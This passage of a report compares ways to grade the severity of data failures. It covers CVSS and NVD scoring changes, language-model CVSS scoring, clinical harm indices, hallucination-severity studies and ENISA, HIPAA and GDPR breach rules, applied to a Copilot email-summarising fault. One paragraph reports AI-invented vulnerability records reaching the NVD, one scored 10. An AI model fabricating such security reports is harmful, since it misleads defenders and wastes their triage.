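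For data failures, the bigger gap is that the researchers did not test the ratings for Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability, because a pilot had shown that these depend heavily on context. One pilot participant found it "unclear which exact data gets endangered". In the main survey, participants left 67 comments about missing context for those three metrics, compared with 20 for the three that were tested. Confidentiality ratings could well be less consistent than the ones in the study, and they decide almost the whole score of a leak.

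The survey also included two weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, such as a missing cookie setting that would have made certain attacks harder. Under FIRST's rules they should score 0, but participants rated them inconsistently too, and some questioned whether CVSS suits such weaknesses. By Microsoft's account, the Copilot email fault belongs in this group.

### One score for every setting

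The software project curl, a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet, refuses to use CVSS. Curl has more than twenty billion installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, argues in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) that people run it in too many configurations for a single score to describe a flaw in all of them. The curl team instead uses its own knowledge of the code to grade flaws as low, medium, high or critical.

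When a vulnerability record lacks a score, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may add one. In late 2024 it gave 9.1 (Critical) to a curl flaw that the curl team had graded low. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3, and within ninety minutes the agency changed it to 3.4 without explanation. By then several security websites had reported a critical flaw in curl.

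The change from 9.1 to 3.4 is weaker evidence against CVSS than it first appears. CISA's analysts used the same scale both times, so they probably misjudged the flaw the first time. Stenberg's broader point about context doesn't depend on this example.

FIRST responds that the Base score is only a starting point, which customers should adjust with the Environmental metrics. Bruce, a member of Intel's product security team, replied to the CERT/CC critique in a similar way in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), arguing that using the score by itself is a beginner's mistake in vulnerability management. A member of the CVSS group also commented under Stenberg's post that the group is discussing separate scores for each platform.

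Adjustment makes a large difference when people do it. In *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017), Manion, a CERT/CC manager who had contributed to CVSS, compared CERT/CC's version 2 scores before and after adjustment. On the Base metrics alone, 47% were High and 8% were Low. With the Environmental metrics included, 8% were High and 62% were Low. FIRST is therefore right that context matters, but a reader who sees only Base scores sees much higher severity ratings. Stenberg describes scanners that raise an alert for any flaw above a certain score, and firms whose contracts require them to deal with those alerts within a fixed number of days.

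Version 2 also had an Environmental metric called Target Distribution, which recorded what share of an organisation's systems a flaw could affect. It was the closest CVSS has come to measuring scope, but FIRST removed it in version 3. Manion listed its removal among the scale's problems.

A Base score does not account for how widely the flawed software is used. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of websites used, let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory. It scored only 5.0 (Medium) under version 2 and 7.5 (High) under version 3. The NVD chose the same version 3 metric values for EchoLeak, a flaw in one company's assistant, so the two have the same Base score.

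Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) objected in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that CVSS also failed to account for harm to human life, such as harm from flaws in medical devices. The Safety metric in version 4.0 partly addresses this objection, but it doesn't cover harm that follows from a leak.

### Scores and attacks

A high CVSS score is also a poor predictor of exploitation. Manion described patching by Base score as a bad investment, Howland found no correlation between scores and known exploitation, and Spring and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Allodi and Massacci with a similar finding.

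FIRST publishes a separate system for forecasting attacks, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), and does not claim that the CVSS Base score forecasts them. EPSS uses a statistical model trained on records of past exploitation to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A flaw can score 9.8 on CVSS and have an EPSS probability below 1%.

This objection counts against CVSS more as a measure of risk than of severity, since a flaw that would be disastrous if exploited is severe even if nobody exploits it. Still, half of the Base metrics in version 3.1 describe how easy an attack would be, so it seems fair to expect those metrics to be somewhat related to whether attacks happen.

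### Fewer second opinions

Until April 2026, anyone who doubted a vendor's score could usually compare it with the NVD's. Since then, NIST has scored only some flaws. Submissions to the catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year, its backlog kept growing. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Growth has continued, and by November the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

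The new policy came in a statement from NIST (2026) on 15 April. The NVD still lists every flaw, but NIST gives priority to three groups when it adds details such as scores and affected products:

- flaws that CISA lists as known to have been exploited;
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity defines it.

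NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has already supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to request a score, and it will consider requests as resources allow. It moved the backlog of flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

NIST does not exclude AI software as a class from scoring, but it does not give it priority either. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the categories of critical software, including operating systems, web browsers and backup tools, and AI is not among them. The definition in NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* is broader. It includes software designed to control access to data, which could plausibly cover the system that enforces sensitivity labels, and software that works outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access, which could cover some AI agents. Microsoft 365 probably qualifies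 for scoring anyway because federal agencies use it. NIST may not score vulnerabilities in a small open-source AI tool that no agency uses. If the developer doesn't score them either, they will have no score unless CISA provides one.

When large vendors score their own flaws, the new policy removes a routine second opinion. Microsoft scored EchoLeak itself, so under this policy NIST would not routinely have added its 7.5, and readers would have seen only Microsoft's 9.3. NIST's analysts may still step in if they notice that the guidelines or the public information don't support a score. Microsoft's score was the higher of the two, which is somewhat reassuring about Microsoft, but a vendor that scored its own flaw too low would be just as hard to catch.

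### Scoring by language model

Automation might restore some of this coverage. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD with AI and automated workflows, with replies due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tested whether language models could assign CVSS scores. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and asked for the eight Base metrics of version 3.1. They withheld the CVE numbers because a model that saw one could recall the published score instead of working it out. They compared the models against a baseline that always chose each metric's most common value.

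| Metric | Baseline | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 63% | 89% |
| Attack Complexity | 84% | 85% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% |
| Average of all eight | 57% | 79% |

GPT-5 was the best of the six models overall, with an average of 79%, which means it got about 1.7 of the eight metrics wrong per flaw. The models had trouble telling Low from High on Confidentiality, a choice that changes the Copilot email fault's score from 4.3 to 6.5.

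The researchers attribute many of the errors to descriptions that leave out what a scorer needs. Part of their evidence is GPT-4o's explanation of its errors on a small sample, which cited missing details such as the privileges an attacker needed. This evidence is weak because a model's explanation of its own mistakes may not be the real reason. The pattern of errors is more persuasive. All six models got Availability wrong on the same 28.7% of flaws, and combining their answers raised average accuracy by only about one point over GPT-5 alone. Newer models would probably interpret the descriptions better, but they can't recover details that the descriptions omit.

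Faulty labels could explain some of the shared errors too. The researchers treated the published metric values as correct, but if experienced people split 70 to 30 over an Attack Vector, some of the answers counted as errors may have been better than the official ones. Longer descriptions did not lead to better scores, so vendors would need to state particular facts, such as what data an attacker could reach, rather than just write more. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA set out a framework for better vulnerability records in September.

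A scorer that relies on the description also cannot tell when the description is false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 catalogued flaws from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws still reached the NVD, and one received the maximum score of 10.

### Where AI data failures fare worse

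The CVSS formula's weaknesses are the same for all software. Its weights are no better or worse founded for AI assistants, and the confusion over Attack Vector affects PDF readers as much as chatbots.

The missing context behind a Confidentiality rating is a more serious problem for AI than for conventional software, where an analyst can often learn from the documentation what data a component holds. The data an assistant can reveal depends on each user's permissions, mailbox contents and questions, so even a careful vendor could not put it in a description. Disagreement about boundaries is also more likely, because an assistant works across systems that used to be separate, as the EchoLeak scores show.

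FIRST's remedy for missing context also works less well for AI systems. A firm that uses curl can check how it uses curl and adjust the score, but a firm that uses a hosted assistant may have little to base an adjustment on. EPSS doesn't help with a fault that involves no attacker, because it estimates the likelihood of exploitation.

The loss of routine NVD scores matters most in the same cases. NIST's analysts work only from public information, so they could not have counted the emails that Copilot summarised. But they could publish a different score from the vendor's, and readers could then see that the facts were open to dispute.

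## What do clinical harm indices do when harm cannot be confirmed?

A clinician who uses a harm index starts with what happened to the patient, whereas a CVSS score describes what an attacker could do with a flaw. Hospitals have used harm indices for more than two decades, often on errors whose outcome nobody could establish, so these indices may offer a way to grade the Copilot email fault.

### The NCC MERP index

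The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body, publishes an index that sorts medication errors by outcome. The table gives a shortened form of the current version (NCC MERP, 2022).

| Category | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error | No error |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
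| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one | Error, harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed life support, such as resuscitation | Error, harm |
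| I | Death | Error, death |

In an invented example, a hospital stores two strengths of warfarin, a blood thinner, in boxes that look alike (category A). A pharmacist picks the wrong box, and a nurse notices before the patient takes a tablet (B). If the patient swallows the tablet and nothing happens, the error is a C. If staff have to test the patient's blood for two days before they can rule out harm, it is a D. A bleed that staff treat makes it an E, extra nights in hospital make it an F, and lasting brain damage makes it a G. If staff have to resuscitate the patient, it is an H, and if the patient dies, it is an I.

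The order of the categories doesn't always match how badly the patient ends up. Category H ranks above category G, so a patient who needs resuscitation and recovers fully gets a worse grade than one who permanently loses the use of an arm.

Category D comes closest to handling uncertain harm. The same harmless mistake can fall under C or D, depending on whether the patient had to be monitored to confirm there was no harm, so the need to check raises the grade. But D covers only cases where the monitoring produced an answer. No category covers a patient who needed monitoring and never got it, or who went home before the test.

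NCC MERP's *Two Decades* explains that the council widened categories E to I to cover errors that "may have contributed to or resulted in" harm. If a patient bleeds after a warfarin error but might have bled anyway, the new wording lets a grader record the harm without proving that the error caused it, but it doesn't help a grader who can't tell whether the patient bled.

Two of NCC MERP's definitions matter for data failures. Harm includes impairment of emotional or psychological function, so serious distress can count even without physical injury. An error of omission, such as a missed dose, always counts as reaching the patient, so it can't be Category B.

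### Where the unknown cases go

Ambulance crews routinely face the gap in category D, because they hand patients over after a short journey and may never learn what happened next. *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events* contains a modified NCC MERP index for them. In this version, category C also covers errors that could have caused harm when the crew's contact with the patient was too brief to tell whether they did. This added meaning is marked EMS (emergency medical services).

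The wording makes the doubt clear, but the letter C otherwise means that the error did no harm. Anyone who counts the Cs without the EMS mark will therefore treat unknown outcomes as harmless.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, lets reporters record that the duration of harm is unknown. Its Common Formats, which are standard forms for reporting patient-safety events, include a Harm Scale that AHRQ (2012) split into two questions in version 1.2. One covers the extent of harm, which can be severe, moderate, mild or none. The other covers how long the harm will probably last, which can be permanent (a year or more), temporary or unknown. "Unknown" is a sensible option for duration, since a nurse who can see an injury may not know whether it will heal within a year. Version 1.2 is still in use alongside version 2.0, and the 2026 edition of AHRQ's *NPSD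 Chartbooks* draws on about 3.1 million reports in the two formats.

The AHRQ scale measures residual harm, which AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023) defines as harm that remains after staff discover the incident and try to limit the damage. An overdose that staff reverse in time might therefore count as no harm on the AHRQ scale but as a D on the NCC MERP index. The definition also assumes that staff discover the incident, so a grader would have no point from which to measure residual harm after a silent failure.

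In version 1.2, AHRQ dropped version 1.1's question about how many patients an incident reached. FIRST later made a similar cut when it removed Target Distribution from CVSS.

Staff in England's health service who report an incident can now enter several patients, each with their own degree of harm, and NHS England (2026) publishes the highest degree for each incident. Its figures for January to March 2026 leave out 64,223 incidents, about 8% of those reported, in which the number of patients affected was unknown. NHS England thinks these records probably involved no patients, and it is still checking. The omission hardly matters if that is correct, but otherwise the figures exclude incidents that affected an unknown number of patients.

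### Harm that did not happen

Researchers who study medication errors often can't learn the outcome, either because nobody follows up with the patients or because an observer steps in to stop the mistake. Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, therefore separate actual harm, which a grader judges after the event, from potential harm, which a grader predicts. They add that a severity grade describes the harm and not the mistake, since a trivial mistake can kill a patient and a shocking one can cause no harm.

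Several teams have adapted the NCC MERP index to predict harm. Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, planned to check 2,100 drips in English hospitals against the doctors' orders. Observers would grade each error by the harm it would probably have caused if nobody had caught it. The team also split category A in two to record small departures from the paperwork separately.

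In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior newborn specialists from other hospitals graded each error as if it had reached the child, which ruled out categories A and B. They knew the child's age, weight and recent laboratory results but not what had happened to the child. A grade stood if at least two specialists agreed on it. When all three differed, the researchers discussed the error separately and left it out of the analysis. Leaving these errors out probably made the grading look more certain than it was across the full set.

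Assunção-Costa and colleagues instead used Dean and Barber's scale, which runs from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death). Each error gets the average score from a panel, which needs at least three judges to be reliable. Four judges rated 83% of the 203 errors observed in a Brazilian hospital as moderate, with averages between 2.6 and 7.7. Some of that clustering may come from the method, since averaging pulls disputed cases towards the middle and assumes equal steps on the scale.

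In one error that the judges rated as potentially severe, a nurse offered a warfarin tablet to the wrong patient. The observer intervened and the patient never took it, so the actual harm was nil. Both grades are correct, and a hospital that recorded only one would lose information about either the outcome or the risk.

### Do clinicians agree on the grade?

Agreement between raters on these scales is mostly moderate. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of a medication-error database graded 27 written scenarios on the NCC MERP index. For *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety* (2015), researchers sent hospital quality and safety managers scenarios to rate on version 1.1 of the scale in 2011 and version 1.2 in 2012. For *Development and Interrater Agreement of a Novel Classification System*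 (2023), Stone, Jiang and colleagues had four doctors grade 174 real cases from an ear, nose and throat department on three scales, including Clavien-Dindo, which surgeons use for complications, and the team's own new scale, QICS.

| Scale | Raters and material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP | 101 database users, 27 scenarios | 0.61 |
| NCC MERP, nine categories merged into six | Same | 0.74 |
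| AHRQ version 1.1 | Survey of 921 managers | 0.51 |
| AHRQ version 1.2 | Survey of 13,280 managers | 0.47 |
| AHRQ version 1.2, experienced raters only | Subset of the 2012 survey | 0.58 |
| NCC MERP | 4 doctors, 174 real cases | 0.33 |
| Clavien-Dindo | Same | 0.47 |
| QICS | Same | 0.42 |

The survey sizes in the table are the numbers of managers who received the questionnaire, and many probably didn't reply.

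The gap between 0.61 and 0.33 for the same index has at least two plausible causes. Written scenarios are tidier than real cases, and the NCC MERP index was designed for medication errors, while many of the department's cases were presumably surgical complications. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence about how the index performs on medication errors. It may be the better guide for data failures, because they are even less like medication errors than surgical complications are.

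With both versions of the AHRQ scale, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score in 3 of the 9 scenarios. AHRQ's redesign mostly changed where raters disagreed. They struggled to separate an injury that needed only extra treatment from temporary harm in version 1.1, and moderate harm from the levels on either side of it in version 1.2.

In *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017) had clinicians grade eight types of event, including falls, infections and pressure ulcers. They estimated that a single rater would put about 5% of the reviews for severe harm in the wrong category, and that adding a second rater would make the grades much more reliable. Pharmacists were slightly more consistent than doctors or nurses, so two pharmacists could be as reliable as three doctors.

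Training seems to help more than flowcharts do. In the 2007 study, participants who used a paper or computer algorithm to choose a category agreed no better than those who had only the index. By contrast, three pharmacists in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* graded the same patient records and met to discuss their differences. Their lowest kappa on potential severity was 0.76 before the main work began and 1.0 a year later. A small team that resolves its differences uses the scale consistently, though its ratings can still be wrong.

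### Harm grades for clinical AI

Researchers have begun to grade language models' errors by harm. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to test the usual measure of reliability, the share of answers that contain a hallucination, meaning content that no source supports. That measure counts an invented citation in otherwise sound advice the same as an invented treatment. They instead sorted the hallucinations by what would happen if a clinician acted on them.

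| Tier | Example | Answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical: could change treatment | A treatment protocol that does not exist | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational: could waste time or money | A bracket system that does not exist | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic: makes the answer harder to check | A citation that nobody can find | 420 (84.0%) |
| Any hallucination | | 449 (89.8%) |

An answer can fall into more than one tier. Rates of hallucination of any kind varied widely across models, from 73% to 100%. Rates in the clinical tier ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no model was reliably better than another. The clinical errors also clustered heavily on the same questions, so their severity depended more on the question than on the model. Similarly, the damage from an email assistant's fault may depend mainly on what is in the mailbox.

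These figures are not everyday error rates, because the researchers planted something fictitious in 45 of the questions and their coding rules largely confined the clinical tier to those questions. They also defined the tiers themselves, after the main analysis. In a sample of 50 answers, two coders agreed on every invented appliance, protocol and attribution, but each kind appeared only three to six times, and Allaf and Ozcan warn against reading much into the agreement.

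The researchers' handling of citations shows how unknowns affect a total. A database search could confirm a citation, find nothing, or fail before it finished. If every unconfirmed citation counts as a hallucination, 89.8% of answers contain at least one. If only citations that a completed search could not find count, the figure is 74.2%.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the AHRQ scale to hospital records. For 256 patients with acute poisoning, two models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1, wrote the first senior doctor's ward-round record from earlier notes. Three senior emergency physicians, who did not know who had written each record, compared these with the doctors' own records and rated potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

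| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (out of 25) | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Average potential harm per record | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Average potential harm per error | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Records rated 4 or higher | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek had the best quality score and the most errors, so a hospital that looked only at quality would have missed the extra risk. Zhu and colleagues' counts of high-harm records don't support their conclusion that the models produced significantly more of them than the physicians did (p = 0.02). A standard chi-square test on those counts, 8, 5 and 2 out of 256, gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

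They report no significant difference in average harm per record, but a recalculation from their published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value far below 0.001. The simplest reading is that the models made more errors than the physicians, and that each error was about as harmful. The top scores on the scale are also hard to tell apart, because 4 means permanent harm, 5 means lifelong injury or disfigurement, and 6 means severe permanent harm.

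### MITRE's rubric for medical devices

Hospitals also depend on devices that attackers can reach, such as infusion pumps, but CVSS has no clinical questions. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, therefore wrote a guide under contract to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The guide, *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), turns each CVSS 3.0 metric into a series of questions. For Confidentiality, the analyst considers separately whether an attacker could read personal health data, monitoring data, therapy settings, details of clinical work, or passwords.

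Unlike plain CVSS, the rubric lets an analyst answer "Unknown", in which case the analyst uses the worst-case value. One "Unknown" in the Confidentiality questions makes that metric High, and an "Unknown" for Scope makes it Changed. The answers are kept in an extended vector, a longer version of the CVSS vector string, where the "Unknown" stays visible. Two flaws can therefore have the same score, but their extended vectors show where the analyst knew the answer and where the analyst assumed the worst. The ambulance index instead puts its unknowns under a letter that means no harm.

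Coley and Chase also treat a privacy breach as something that either happened or did not, so they tell analysts to rate Confidentiality High, not Low, if an attacker can read any personal or health data. The analyst then records whether the data could cover 500 or more patients, a number that may trigger a legal duty to notify. The answer does not affect the score, so a leak of one patient's name scores the same as a leak of a whole hospital's records.

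The working group behind the rubric knew about this gap and listed the number of affected patients among the things missing from CVSS 3.0. It argued reasonably that the score should exclude a related number, how many devices share a flaw, because the risk to any one device doesn't grow when others have the same flaw. That reasoning works for a patient deciding whether to worry about a pump, but a regulator deciding which of two flaws to address first needs to know how many devices have each one.

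The FDA approved the rubric as a development tool on fairly thin evidence. According to its *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision*, four manufacturers tried the rubric on seven real flaws and seven theoretical ones. The summary lists six flaws that the manufacturers had already scored without the rubric. When they rescored these with it, three kept their severity category and two dropped. The other rose from 5.3 to 8.0 because the rubric's questions led the team to consider data it had overlooked. Participants always preferred the rubric's result, but they had just worked through it, and there was no independent measure of the right answer.

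In another test, pairs of teams from the same manufacturer scored three flaws and reached the same severity category each time. The FDA compared this with how often the NVD and ICS-CERT, a US government team that published advisories on device flaws, had agreed about medical devices. The comparison favors the rubric, because colleagues who know a product should agree more often than two outside agencies. The agencies' figures are still useful because they cover Confidentiality, which the CVSS user survey did not test. The agencies chose the same value for Confidentiality only 66% of the time, the lowest of the eight metrics, compared with 95% for User Interaction.

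Under the rubric, a hospital that answered "Unknown" on both Confidentiality and Scope would score the Copilot email fault 7.7 (High), although the fault scores 0.0 if Microsoft's account is right. This is only an illustration, since Copilot is not a medical device.

### From patients to records

The clinical approach depends on being able to examine the patient. If blood tests stay normal for a few days after a warfarin error, clinicians can confirm that it caused no harm and classify it as category D. Examining a leaked record can't show whether anyone read it, because reading and copying leave the original unchanged. An access log is the closest equivalent to a blood test, but it covers only the system that kept it. If someone pasted a summary into a private message, the log would show the summary but nothing that happened afterward.

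Waiting doesn't rule out harm from a leak either, because a copied diagnosis is still accurate in ten years, whereas warfarin leaves the body. Changing a leaked password is what category D calls an intervention to prevent harm, but there is no equivalent for a leaked medical history.

Predicting harm is also harder with a leak. The newborn specialists had weights and laboratory results, and they knew roughly what a wrong dose does to a child of a given size. Someone grading a leak has to guess who might read it and what harm could follow. A colleague and a journalist would do very different things with the same draft, and a grader outside the company may not know what the draft contained.

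Other parts of the clinical approach transfer well to AI failures. A grader can record whether a failure reached anyone separately from whether it hurt them, and can grade actual and potential harm separately. Using two or three raters takes little extra work. The clinical definition of harm is also broader than anything in CVSS, since it can include the serious distress a person may suffer when their biopsy result leaks, even if no attacker touched a system.

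NCC MERP wrote its index for medicines, so it applies to the Copilot fault only by analogy, and the grade depends on who counts as the patient. If the patient is the customer, the failed data loss prevention rule resembles a missed dose that reached the customer, so the grade is at least a C. An administrator who needed to search Copilot's stored responses, and found that only the people who wrote the emails had received summaries, could grade it a D. An administrator who never searched, like the ambulance crew, faces a real possibility of harm and has no way to judge it. For people outside Microsoft, this is also the best description of the fault as a whole.

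The grade may be lower if the patient is instead the person an email is about, such as an employee whose illness a manager describes in a draft. If, as Microsoft says, the manager received a summary of their own draft and nothing reached the employee, the grade would be B.

Giving the whole fault a single grade would require a rule for combining these cases. NHS England uses the worst outcome among the patients affected, so one customer with a damaging disclosure would determine the overall grade. To apply that rule, Microsoft would need to know what happened at every affected customer, and it has not said how many there were.

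## How do data-breach rules grade a leak when nobody knows who saw the data?

A leaked record doesn't show who has read it, and data-protection rules differ widely on what an organisation should do when it can't find out. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds at most half a point to a severity score in that case. US health-privacy law requires the organisation to show that the leak was probably harmless, and the new laws on AI mostly apply only after somebody has suffered harm.

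### ENISA's formula

ENISA developed its method with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) is a working document that predates the EU's current data-protection law. It defines severity as the estimated size of the potential impact on the people whose data leaked. The organisation that held the data calculates it as follows:

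Severity = data processing context × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach

Data processing context runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how damaging the data could be. Each kind of data has a starting score: 1 for simple data such as names and contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as location, 3 for financial data, and 4 for sensitive data such as health or political views. The organisation then adjusts for context. A list of names and telephone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 3 if it comes from a pharmacy that specialises in diabetes, and 4 if it names undercover police officers. A medical certificate that only confirms good health drops from 4 to 1. An organisation that knows of no reason to adjust keeps the starting score. When several kinds of data leak together, the highest score counts.

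Ease of identification ranges from 0.25 to 1 and lowers the result when a reader would struggle to tell whom the data describe. A full name shared by many people in a country scores 0.25, while a full name with a date of birth and an email address scores 1.

The circumstances can only add points. For a loss of confidentiality, ENISA gives three values:

- 0 if there is no evidence of illegal processing, as with a laptop lost in transit;
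- 0.25 if the data went to a number of known recipients, as with an email sent to the wrong people;
- 0.5 if the data went to an unknown number of recipients, as with a post on an internet message board.

Damage to the data's accuracy and damage to its availability can each add as much as 0.5 to the score, and malicious intent adds 0.5. A total below 2 is Low, from 2 to just under 3 is Medium, from 3 to just under 4 is High, and 4 or more is Very High. The ratings range from Low, where people face a few irritations, to Very High, where they may face consequences they never overcome.

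The half point for unknown recipients rarely changes the severity band. The four context scores and four identification scores make 16 combinations, and adding 0.5 moves only two of them into a higher band. These are 2 × 0.75 and 3 × 0.5, which both rise from 1.5 to 2.0, the bottom of Medium. Adding 0.25 for known recipients changes no bands.

ENISA raises the score when an organisation knows that data got out but not how many people have it, and leaves the score unchanged when the organisation doesn't know whether anyone has the data. A silent failure starts out with no increase, because by definition nobody has evidence that anything went wrong.

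### The Copilot emails under the formula

A customer could apply the formula to the Copilot email fault, although the emails here have to be invented. If only the person who wrote each email saw a summary of it, as Microsoft's account implies, the customer has no evidence of illegal processing and adds 0. If the summaries reached an unknown number of other people, the customer adds 0.5. ENISA counts software bugs as non-malicious, so intent adds nothing in either case.

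| Content of the email | Context × identification | Only the author saw it | Unknown number of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's contact details | 1 × 1 | 1.0 (Low) | 1.5 (Low) |
| Pay details of someone the email only partly identifies | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 (Low) | 2.0 (Medium) |
| A named employee's pay details | 3 × 1 | 3.0 (High) | 3.5 (High) |
| A named employee's diagnosis | 4 × 1 | 4.0 (Very High) | 4.5 (Very High) |

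The score depends almost entirely on the content of the email. A diagnosis scores Very High even if the only reader was the manager who typed it, because the first two terms measure what a reader could do with the data, on the assumption that someone reads it.

One could object that the "only the author" column should not exist. ENISA defines a loss of confidentiality as access by people who lack authorisation or a legitimate purpose, and the author of an email has both, so on that reading there was no breach to grade. The customer then has to choose between no breach and Very High, depending on whether a summary that went back to its author counts as exposure. The formula has no term for the probability that somebody else saw the summary.

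The number of people affected doesn't change the score either. If a breach affects more than 100 people, the organisation attaches a flag for the regulator, but a leak of one diagnosis and a leak of 100,000 both start from 4.0. ENISA suggests that national authorities could include the number of people in the circumstances term instead. That wouldn't settle the score for the Copilot fault, because the number of people affected is also unknown.

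### HIPAA's presumption

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health data that hospitals, insurers and their contractors hold. Under HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, any impermissible use or disclosure of such data counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that the data have been compromised. It has to consider at least four factors:

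- what the data contain, and how easily someone could identify the patients;
- who used or received the data without authorisation;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data;
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

The organisation carries the burden of proof and must keep the assessment on file. If it can't meet that burden, it must write to every affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must report breaches affecting 500 or more people to HHS by the same deadline, but can report smaller ones annually. It has no duty to notify if encryption made the data unreadable.

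HHS adopted the presumption in 2013 to replace a test based on harm to the patient. AAPC, a training body for medical coders, cites the health-IT specialist Lisa Gallagher, who explained that harm was too subjective to assess. According to Healthcare Compliance Pros, a consultancy, HHS also thought some organisations had set the threshold for a breach much higher than it intended. This was the regulator's impression rather than a count of unreported breaches, but it is what one would expect when organisations judge the harm from their own leaks.

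The new test is imprecise. In *Advanced Breach Notification*, a conference talk for healthcare managers, Greene (2017) complained that it was still unclear what "compromised" means or whether one factor can outweigh the others. Two hospitals with the same leak could therefore reach different conclusions, each with documentation to support it.

Suppose a US hospital had used Copilot during the fault, and Copilot had summarised a doctor's labelled draft about a patient. The hospital would first ask whether the summary was an impermissible use under HIPAA. It might not be if the hospital's contract let Copilot process health data, because the hospital's own labelling rule is not part of HIPAA. Even if the use was impermissible, an exception would probably apply. HHS does not count unintentional access as a breach when staff act in good faith and within their authority, which seems to cover a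 doctor reading a summary of her own draft.

The presumption of a breach would matter if the hospital could not show that doctors saw only their own drafts. Copilot's stored responses might confirm whether they did. Without them, the hospital would have to give notice of a breach or find another way to demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised. Another exception covers recipients who could not have retained the information, but it would be hard to apply to an assistant that saves its conversations.

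### The GDPR's 72 hours

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a milder presumption and a much shorter deadline. An organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" to people (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). If the risk is high, the organisation must usually also tell the people affected.

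Under the GDPR, an organisation has to weigh how serious the consequences of a breach could be and how likely they are, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The GDPR's test therefore measures risk, whereas ENISA's formula scores only potential impact. The firm adds that, under EU guidelines, organisations should treat damage as likely when a breach involves special categories of data, which include health records. An organisation that leaks diagnoses therefore can't easily argue that harm is unlikely.

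For the Copilot fault, the duty to notify would have fallen on each customer, since customers decide what happens to their email. A customer that read Microsoft's vaguely worded alert on 3 February would have had until 6 February to decide whether to notify. A customer that checked Copilot's stored responses and found only authors reading summaries of their own email could reasonably conclude that the risk was unlikely, or that no breach had occurred. A customer that couldn't check would have had a weaker case for not notifying.

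In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules so that organisations would notify regulators only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk" and would have 96 hours to do so. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the proposal, which also includes a common reporting template.

Neither change is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks will start only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

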